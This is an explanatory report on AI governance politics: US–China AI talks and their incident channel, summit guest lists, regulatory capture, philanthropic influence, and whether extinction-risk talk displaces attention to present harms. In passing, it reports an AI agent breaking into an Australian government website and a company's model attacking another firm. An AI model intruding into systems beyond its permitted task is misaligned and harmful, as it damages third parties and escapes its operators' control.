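| Setting | A result of Xi's state visit | Part of the trade consultations |

The disputed name could confuse people who read only the American text, because a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could just as well be about chatbots and cyberattacks. Neither account mentions extinction.

The setting probably matters more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks, also negotiate over tariffs. They have direct access to their presidents, which safety researchers lack, and they can strike bargains across subjects. But a dispute over soybeans or chips could also halt the talks on runaway AI agents. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's use of advanced chips.

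### What is the incident channel for?

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Straits Times report in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

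Such a channel could have helped if the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in 2026 had broken into a Chinese ministry's network instead. Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. Washington could have quickly told them that it was an accident and which company could stop it.

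The message would help only if Beijing believed it. A government caught spying could falsely blame a stray agent, and the recipient could not easily check. Washington would also have to know about the accident in time. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Australian breach, so the channel can be only as fast as companies are at detecting accidents and reporting them to their governments.

The practical details are still missing. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had talked of incidents that amount to national security threats. That description might have excluded the Hugging Face attack, because an American company's model attacked another private firm and injured nobody. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due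 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

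VOA, the US government's broadcaster, confirmed that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Rediff (2026) compares Bessent's account with that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi could equally have meant weapons, chatbots or power grids. China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems either, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

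Even Bessent's version is unclear about its scope, because the first half of his statement covers "any" military decision and the second half only "major" actions. Warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow, and these would break a rule that covered any decision. A rule limited to major actions would need a definition of "major". Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation in advance and let the software choose the targets. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

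Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House put that promise in writing. In the week after Shenzhen, China also issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The statement is vague and commits neither country to much, but Dutch diplomats can quote it, unlike a conversation that one side described on television.

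The understanding is still useful if it is real, because a war started by software misreading a radar image is one of the few ways today's AI could lead to mass death. But the understanding has little to do with loss of control over a frontier model, which could happen in a company's laboratory without any military involvement.

### Did the November exchange take place?

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. By 4 December, no public report had appeared that it took place. It may still have happened, since officials have no duty to announce a meeting. But China's commerce ministry told reporters about the September talks within a few days, so a week without any word suggests that the dialogue either was delayed or produced no results.

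Relations had not improved in the meantime. On 4 December, a Chinese spokesman warned of a "technological iron curtain" hours after Jensen Huang told Congress that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

### Is a small forum better for extreme risks?

The UN bodies and the US–China talks differ from the summits in who takes part, what outsiders can see, and whether the result can bind anyone.

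| | AI summits | Security Council | UN panel and Global Dialogue | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries at first, about 90 by 2026 | 15 countries | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Two |
| The US and China | Both endorsed only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts | Both present, each with a veto | The US voted against the panel's members; China supports the UN's role | Both, at a high level |
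| What the public sees | Declarations, but not the drafts | Open sessions, but not private consultations | A published report and a summary | Whatever officials choose to say |
| Power to bind | None | Yes, if no permanent member objects | None | None so far; the two could sign a treaty |

The best argument for the United States and China talking alone is that most frontier developers are in one or the other. If both governments could keep their own companies' models under control, most of the immediate danger would be gone, and 90 signatures would add little. Two delegations can also tell each other things they would not say in front of a hundred others, such as how a model got around its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without going through the UN, after a crisis in which messages had taken hours to arrive. Ó hÉigeartaigh used similar reasoning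 when he proposed a separate process on security risks after the Paris summit.

The case against is partly about fairness, since neither Trump nor Xi answers to the people of Nigeria or Brazil, who would share the danger. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that the risks cross borders so easily that no country can stay unaffected, and they want a global system with the UN at its centre. They wrote for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, with a drafting team from Chinese institutions, and their conclusion unsurprisingly matches China's official policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh has not necessarily changed his mind, because a small group could handle the security risks while the UN handled the rest.

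Leaving other countries out also causes practical problems. Australia would not have learned about the breach of its Medicare website through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Two governments cannot contain a model once a company has published its weights, because anyone with enough computers can run it. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to have two tracks so that there is both a small forum and a wide one.

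One compromise is for a few countries to negotiate an agreement and then open it to everyone. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took under two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and more than a hundred countries later joined. But France and China, which had not helped write it, refused to sign and went on testing above ground for years. A small forum seems well suited to warnings, where speed and secrecy help. For limits on what developers may build, countries that could refuse to join, as France and China did, would need to be involved early.

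### Why does each side refuse what the other wants?

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was far ahead and would stay there, and that he would not stifle a technology that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He said the government would watch it "through the Department of Justice". Kratsios applied the same principle to the talks with China, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

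*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He added that "whoever wins SI wins". The administration is more consistent about who should make the rules than about how many there should be. It uses export controls to limit which chips foreign companies may buy, but it will not let other countries decide what American companies may train.

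China takes nearly the opposite position. It favours global governance with the UN as its "main channel", a phrase that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated on 28 September. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter had asked him whether a two-country dialogue meant that China was moving towards the American model, and he did not accept that it did. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he described the dialogue as a path towards AI "for good and for all".

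China will not slow its own development, though, and it defends this position by appealing to equal rights. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that every country may develop and use AI, and that no bloc should obstruct another's progress. Chinese officials speak of balancing development and safety, which implies that safety is no reason to stop. China also has a strategic reason to continue, because a joint slowdown while the United States limits its access to chips would preserve the American lead. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed the AI talks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports.

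The accusation has some merit. The newest American restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models without any agreement between the two countries. But China's support for the UN commits it to little as long as the panel and the Dialogue cannot inspect Chinese laboratories. Beijing has gone further on security than on the speed of development, proposing its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

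Both governments can therefore exchange testing methods and warnings without abandoning their public positions. A pause is much harder, because the United States would have to accept limits that others could verify, and China would have to stop while behind.

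## Who is invited to speak, and who is left out?

Since 2023, critics have objected to the guests chosen by the organisers of hearings, forums and summits. Technology companies supplied about two-fifths of the guests at the Senate's first six Insight Forums and made up almost half of the non-governmental organisations at Bletchley. Their share varied between sessions, and the most powerful politicians tended to attend the sessions where it was largest.

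### How many guests came from companies?

*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is the news site Tech Policy Press's running account of the forums. The figures below for the eighth forum and for Bletchley are counted from the published guest lists.

| Event | Guests | From industry | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Insight Forum | 22 people | About 60%, from well-known technology companies | Unions, civil rights groups, researchers |
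| First six forums together | 108 people | 44 (41%) | Nearly 40 from civil society, including unions; 14 academics |
| Eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios | 17 people | 7 (41%), including two investors | 6 from civil society and think tanks, 4 academics |
| Bletchley summit | 86 organisations, leaving out governments and multilateral bodies | 40 (47%) | 46 academic and civil society organisations |

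The nine forums had 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023). Axios (2023) reported that Schumer told critics he had "a balanced and diverse group at the table", and that claim was defensible for the series as a whole. But more than 65 senators attended the first forum, where the big companies had most of the seats, while only two besides the hosts attended the eighth. The ninth, on national security, was also unbalanced, with just three of its 21 guests from civil liberties groups or a union and most of the rest from technology or defence.

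Invited guests did not always get much time to speak. At the fourth forum, sixteen guests shared two hours. Several people told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of that time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said there wasn't enough time for her to raise her hand again.

Formal hearings had a similar mix of speakers. At five congressional hearings on advanced AI between May 2023 and June 2025, eight of the 17 witnesses represented companies, and none represented a union or a civil rights group.

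The UK government's guest list for the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 organisations under academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides Britain's and seven multilateral bodies. Half of the industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The categories are loose. The Technology Innovation Institute, for example, appears under academia and civil society, although it builds AI models and signed the Seoul commitments as a developer six months later.

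Seven of the 46 organizations work largely on extreme risks or fund such work: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which concentrate on present harms, also attended, but no trade union did.

Attendance figures for later summits are much larger, with half a million visitors in New Delhi, but they don't separate guests by sector. Visitors also don't necessarily have a say in a summit's declaration.

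### Should lawmakers learn in private?

In November 2026, Hickok and Rotenberg partly blamed the closed forums for the failure of several AI bills. They also object to the forums on principle, arguing that executives had extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess the executives' claims, and that any risks senators had identified belonged on the public record. Rotenberg, who testified before the 9/11 Commission, notes that it valued public hearings even on national security. The two want the next majority leader to begin with public hearings where workers, teachers, parents and people who have felt the effects of AI testify alongside independent scientists.

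Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent".

The usual reply is that privacy lets members ask basic questions without embarrassment. In 2018 a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users didn't pay, and his answer, "Senator, we run ads", became a standing joke about Congress. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* recalls the exchange and welcomes lawmakers' new willingness to admit how little they know. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had expected nothing from the first forum but said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

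Guests can also speak more frankly in private. A biosecurity expert could explain which step of making a virus becomes easier with an AI model, without making that public. A company's representative may be more willing to estimate the probability of doom than OpenAI's witness was under oath in New York. At the eighth forum, Schumer gave everyone thirty seconds to state their own estimate, and several guests did.

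Schumer did not let senators ask questions at the first forum, the one most of them attended, so closing it to the public can't have helped anyone who was afraid of looking ignorant. Protecting sensitive facts doesn't require an unrecorded meeting either, because a committee can close a hearing, keep a transcript and later publish it without the dangerous passages. In a written statement for the eighth forum, Omaar (2023) compared fears of godlike AI to the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Voters can read her argument, but not any reply Bengio or Russell made.

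### How could companies capture the rules?

Regulatory capture can happen without bribes. The few companies that build the most capable models know more about them than any official does. Lawmakers who realise that they don't understand the technology ask these companies for help, but the companies "are not disinterested", as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) puts it. By choosing what to explain, they influence which dangers seem urgent. When lawmakers start drafting, the companies recommend rules that they already follow or can easily afford. Google could easily bear the expense of a licence that takes twenty lawyers and a year of testing, but a start-up might not survive it.

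Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter test, under which capture requires a policy that goes against the public interest and that industry influence caused. By this test, a company's influence on Congress is not capture if it leads to a good law.

Seventeen interviews with AI policy experts took place in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at British and European organisations. The interviewers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

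Experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten and information management in nine. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas the popular version of the capture argument is about strict rules that keep out competitors.

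The sample is small and leaves out the companies' side. The interviewer also showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably made some answers more common. The study is good evidence of what worried informed outsiders in early 2024, but it can't show that any law would have been different without the companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

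### Which cases fit the argument?

The two versions of capture lead to different predictions. A company that wants to keep out rivals should ask for strict rules, while one that wants to operate freely should resist them.

| Case | Strict rules to keep out rivals | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Altman asks the Senate for licences, May 2023 | Fits, though he wanted lighter rules for small companies | Does not fit |
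| Anthropic's Jack Clark opposes licences, June 2023 | Does not fit | Fits |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose California's SB 1047, 2024 | Does not fit | Fits |
| Altman calls prior approval disastrous, May 2025 | Does not fit | Fits |
| Anthropic endorses California's SB 53, 2025 | Fits poorly, since the heaviest duties fall on large developers | Fits partly, since Anthropic already published a safety framework |
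| Six companies sign an accord that lets them choose their own auditors, 2026 | Does not fit | Fits |

Only Altman's first request clearly supports the popular view that AI companies talk about extinction to get protective laws. Clark had said that licensing "looks like picking winners". The opposition to SB 1047 is especially hard to reconcile with that view, because the companies fought a bill that addressed dangers their own leaders had described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. It also predicts pressure from other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens, so keeping AI companies away from a regulator would not make it neutral.

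Russell also noticed that the guests at the eighth forum who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He has taken a side in this debate himself, but if he is right, money pushed people in that room towards playing down the danger.

The weak-rules version fits better, but it is also easier to satisfy, because a company may oppose a bill that is bad. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford academic, also opposed SB 1047. A better test would trace individual changes to bills. California's lawmakers cut compulsory audits from SB 53 shortly before the final vote, and an investigator could find out who asked for that and why they said they wanted it.

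Accusations of regulatory capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of them, citing investors and executives who would benefit if Congress did not regulate AI.

### Did worried philanthropists buy influence?

Critics make a similar charge against donors who fear that AI could cause human extinction. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. The three senators who ran the Insight Forums with Schumer each had a Horizon fellow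 working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other groups also do so. Critics objected that these donors had ties to the companies Congress might regulate. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the leading companies because only a few could cope with it. She also feared that lawmakers would neglect present harms.

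Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. It said its OpenAI grant had bought no shares, and that rules on frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But according to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document found by Politico, the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued "ideological diversity", which suggests that this shared interest was a preference rather than a requirement.

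Horizon named fellows on its own website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in describing the influence as covert. However, a voter who phoned a senator's office was unlikely to know to look there.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that nine Horizon fellows worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Another Moskovitz foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken fellows, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana hosted a fellow and introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

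The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) looks at Ben Buchanan, who went to the White House from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He helped design the limits on chip sales to China, a policy Anthropic supports. Georgetown continued to pay him, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so his case differs from that of fellows paid by a donor. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

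In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The transfer removes most of his personal profit motive, but his charity will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The evidence about London is weaker. Politico asserted that researchers close to effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was on the Bletchley guest list, so it had access, but Sunak had his own reasons for wanting the summit, and his government used public money to fund its frontier AI taskforce.

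In Washington, the donors' money clearly got their concerns heard, but the results were mixed. Congress never passed the licensing plan. Congressional offices took the fellows because they lacked experts, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the offices would ideally have permanent experts. Until they do, publishing who pays each fellow, as former congressman David Skaggs suggested, would at least let voters judge the conflict of interest for themselves.

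### Who objected to the Bletchley guest list?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data says in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) that it organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. In the text published by UNI Global Union, they described a "closed-door event" preoccupied with the remote dangers of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". ARTICLE 19, a human rights group, called the guest list "far from inclusive".

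Before the summit, Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, said that Bletchley Park was small and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting of about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Afterwards, ministers told the UK Parliament that the governments that signed the declaration represented most of the world's population.

The small venue explains why most of the signatories could not come, but not why the organisers found room for 40 industry organisations and no union. The ministers also changed the subject in their answer, since a warehouse worker sacked by an algorithm may get little help from knowing that her government attended. The letter is less persuasive about civil society as a whole, which had a fair number of places on the first day. On the second day, government leaders met the companies to discuss testing.

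### What did New Delhi change?

Only three of the 27 visiting governments at the Bletchley summit were African. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* argues that safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore harms already common in Africa, such as targeted hate and damage to elections.

Participants agree that India's summit was more open. Elonnai Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe working groups, official pre-summit events and civil society sessions on the main programme. Their side event drew more than 400 people. In Paris, a committee that included members from outside government helped steer the preparations, but access to the main summit was restricted.

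They also found that the extra guests had little influence on decisions. The organisers kept civil society out on the day India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. The researchers thought the summit's lasting image was of the prime minister holding hands with technology executives, mostly American and all men. They call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak on panels but still exclude them from setting the agenda.

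The declaration also disappointed Research ICT Africa, which found its commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and regretted that middle powers had formed no new coalition in New Delhi. Both groups campaign for a larger role for organisations like themselves, but the exclusion they describe on the prime minister's day did happen.

Elonnai Hickok and her colleagues worry that fewer people from poorer countries will take part when the summit moves to Geneva. They want sessions where governments, companies and civil society work on the same text, and a standard way of handling outside contributions. Switzerland has already invited written contributions from anyone. It could show that these have an effect by publishing which ones changed the draft declaration.

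## Does attention to extinction risk displace attention to present harms?

Critics of the guest lists at Bletchley and in the Senate argued that if organisers mostly invited people who build or fear powerful AI, the discussion would be about future machines, and people whom AI already harms would have to wait. This is one form of the displacement claim, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, or action on them. There is little evidence that this happens among the public, and legislatures have generally found it easier to pass laws on present harms than on frontier risk. The claim is most plausible within a single institution with a fixed agenda, such as the Bletchley summit.

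### What the critics said

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The Future of Life Institute cited it in the pause letter of March 2023. The four researchers responded on 31 March in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that the letter steered debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

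They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they thought talking about AI as an agent that might turn on humanity lets its builders escape responsibility. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. Mitchell, who testified in the Senate the following year, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

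In an editorial that June, the journal *Nature* added the political argument that the "spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. *Big bang, low bar*, a critique by a Cambridge philosopher, quotes this complaint (Price, 2024). The editors also thought that doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, a concern that overlaps with the argument about regulatory capture.

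Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, took a milder position in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and a young father sent to prison because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether each of these was not "existential" for the person concerned. She was deliberately using the word more broadly than usual. She also called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats, and announced the American AI Safety Institute. She wanted governments to address the "full spectrum" of risk, and did not claim that attention to extinction risk had displaced attention to present harms.

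The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, made a related argument to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Its co-director's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West, 2026) never mentioned extinction. West complained that people were basing decisions on what they expect AI to become, "rather than what it is today". On this view, exaggerated hopes for future AI can do as much damage as exaggerated fears. Companies, for example, borrow to build data centres because they expect artificial general intelligence. Meanwhile, she said, wholesale electricity prices near some data centres had risen by up to 267% in five years, and employers had attributed 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025.

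### What would have to be true

The displacement claim has three premises: that attention is limited, that discussion of extinction takes up attention present harms would otherwise get, and that governments do less about present harms when those harms get less attention.

Legislative attention is clearly limited, since a committee has only so many hearing days. Most of the disagreement is about whether attention to extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. A hearing on loss of control might replace one on biased hiring software, or one on fishing quotas. It might also bring in members who have never thought about AI and who then ask about hiring. Even if present harms do get less attention, the loss may not affect policy, because attention often leads to nothing. Congress has held many hearings on online privacy without passing a general privacy law.

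The premises of the displacement argument can also hold in one place and fail in another. For example, voters could stay as worried about fraud as ever while a minister reassigns fraud staff to work on biological weapons. A survey of voters would not detect the reassignment, and a list of new laws would not show what voters think.

### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

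The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five news items about existential risks from AI, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*.

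Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group.

| Change in average rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 3,000 people, half of them British | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
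| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, in the first study, about immediate harm too. In every group of the third study, people thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that the immediate harms were more likely.

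One result in the second study does suggest a distraction effect. People who had read about existential risks expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study did not reproduce this result. Its published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so any such distraction was probably small.

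The participants, paid volunteers from an online panel, read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing months of alarming coverage. They could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an official with one budget has to choose between them. The researchers measured support for AI policies, among other things, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

In a release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the displacement claim is false, because the experiments did not test what officials or donors do.

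Extinction may also hold ordinary people's attention less well than present harms do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, do more to raise concern. They work for advocacy groups and wanted to know how to mobilise people, so they had a practical reason to get the answer right. They also wrote that extinction warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation. Ten months later, Coxon's warning set off a rush of proposals in Congress, so a message that does poorly with a sample of the public can still have a large effect on politicians.

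### What did officials spend their time on?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

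Hearings in Congress do not fit that argument very well. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee that heard Altman, Bengio and Russell held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. None of the hearings was devoted to extinction. Two were about specific present concerns (the future of journalism and election deepfakes), three were about rules and legislation in general, and one was about the views of company insiders.

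Hearing titles are a rough guide to what was discussed, since witnesses talked most about extinction at a hearing called "Principles for Regulation". But even there the first questions were about elections and Google's stake in Anthropic. The balance was similar across Schumer's nine forums, where one was about doomsday scenarios and five covered work, high-stakes uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright.

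Other committees went further in the same direction. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) describes an analysis of 28 hearings that year. Lawmakers began the year by playing deepfake audio and discussing a new federal agency, and ended it by examining specific harms in separate sectors. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk in May, so if talk of extinction had been displacing present harms, the hearings should have moved away from specific harms as the year went on. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, many of which prefer sector-by-sector rules to a new agency, so it had a reason to like this result. But a House committee's memo in the records of the U.S. Congress (2023) also describes a series of hearings that autumn on AI in different parts of the economy.

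The Banking Committee hearing at which West testified didn't give much attention to extinction either. In the exchanges published in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about chip sales to China, the industry's debts, and whether taxpayers should bail out AI companies. A banking committee would naturally ask about debt, so this one hearing is weak evidence. A stronger test would classify every AI hearing in one Congress by the harm it addressed. A researcher could start with TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker on AI* (2024), which lists House and Senate hearings up to January 2024.

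The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about the misuse of frontier models, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth had to cover everything else, including elections, bias and human rights. The British government said that it did not mean to play down other harms and that existing international processes and national laws could deal with them better, which is a fair reason for a two-day summit to specialise.

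The case for putting existential risk first is less convincing for people whose governments have weak laws and little influence over technology companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* points to misinformation in Kenya, which was causing harm before today's language models existed. The paper questions whether existential risk should take priority, but it also doubts that the usual list of immediate harms properly describes the problems of poorer countries.

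A second example is Britain's AI institute, whose new remit in 2025 excluded bias while its research on loss of control continued. But ministers cited national security and crime as the reasons for the change, so it does not show that fear of extinction caused it.

### Which harms have governments legislated on?

By late 2026, laws on present harms were more common than laws on frontier risk in most of the places this debate has reached.

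| | Present harms | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Take It Down Act (2025) on sexual deepfakes | No law |
| California | Laws on deepfakes (2024) and companion chatbots (2025) | SB 1047 vetoed (2024); SB 53 signed (2025) |
| New York City | Ban on surveillance pricing passed (November 2026) | Bills still under consideration in October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in England and Wales since 2024 | No law |
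| European Union | AI Act bans practices such as social scoring | AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models |

The Take It Down Act covers real sexual images as well as deepfakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. Only two members of the House voted against the bill. It addressed a clear wrong with identifiable victims, and almost nobody wanted to defend the other side in public. A bill on loss of control over AI lacks these advantages.

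Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were the act's lead Senate sponsors, and by September 2026 they also hoped for a bill on nuclear and biological threats from AI. For these two senators, at least, working on one kind of harm did not rule out working on the other.

Critics can reply that without the talk of extinction there would have been more laws on present harms. Congress still hasn't passed a law specifically against discrimination by automated systems, or a general privacy law. But bills on both subjects were failing before extinction became a subject in Congress. Sponsors introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies check their automated decisions for bias, in 2019 and 2022, and it stalled both times. A broad privacy bill left committee in 2022 with support from both parties but never got a vote in the full House, partly because members disagreed about whether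 it should override state privacy laws. Talk of extinction can't explain these failures, though it could have made later attempts harder.

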